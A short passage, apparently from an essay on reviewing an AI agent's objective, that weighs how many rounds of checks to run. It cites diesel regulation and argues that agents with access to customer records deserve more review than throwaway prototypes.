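Diesel regulation gives good reason to repeat the checks, but nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence against simpler ways of reviewing an objective. Any round of checks may also find a new problem, so the designer has to decide when to stop. An agent with access to customers' records warrants more rounds than one working on a prototype that will soon be thrown away.
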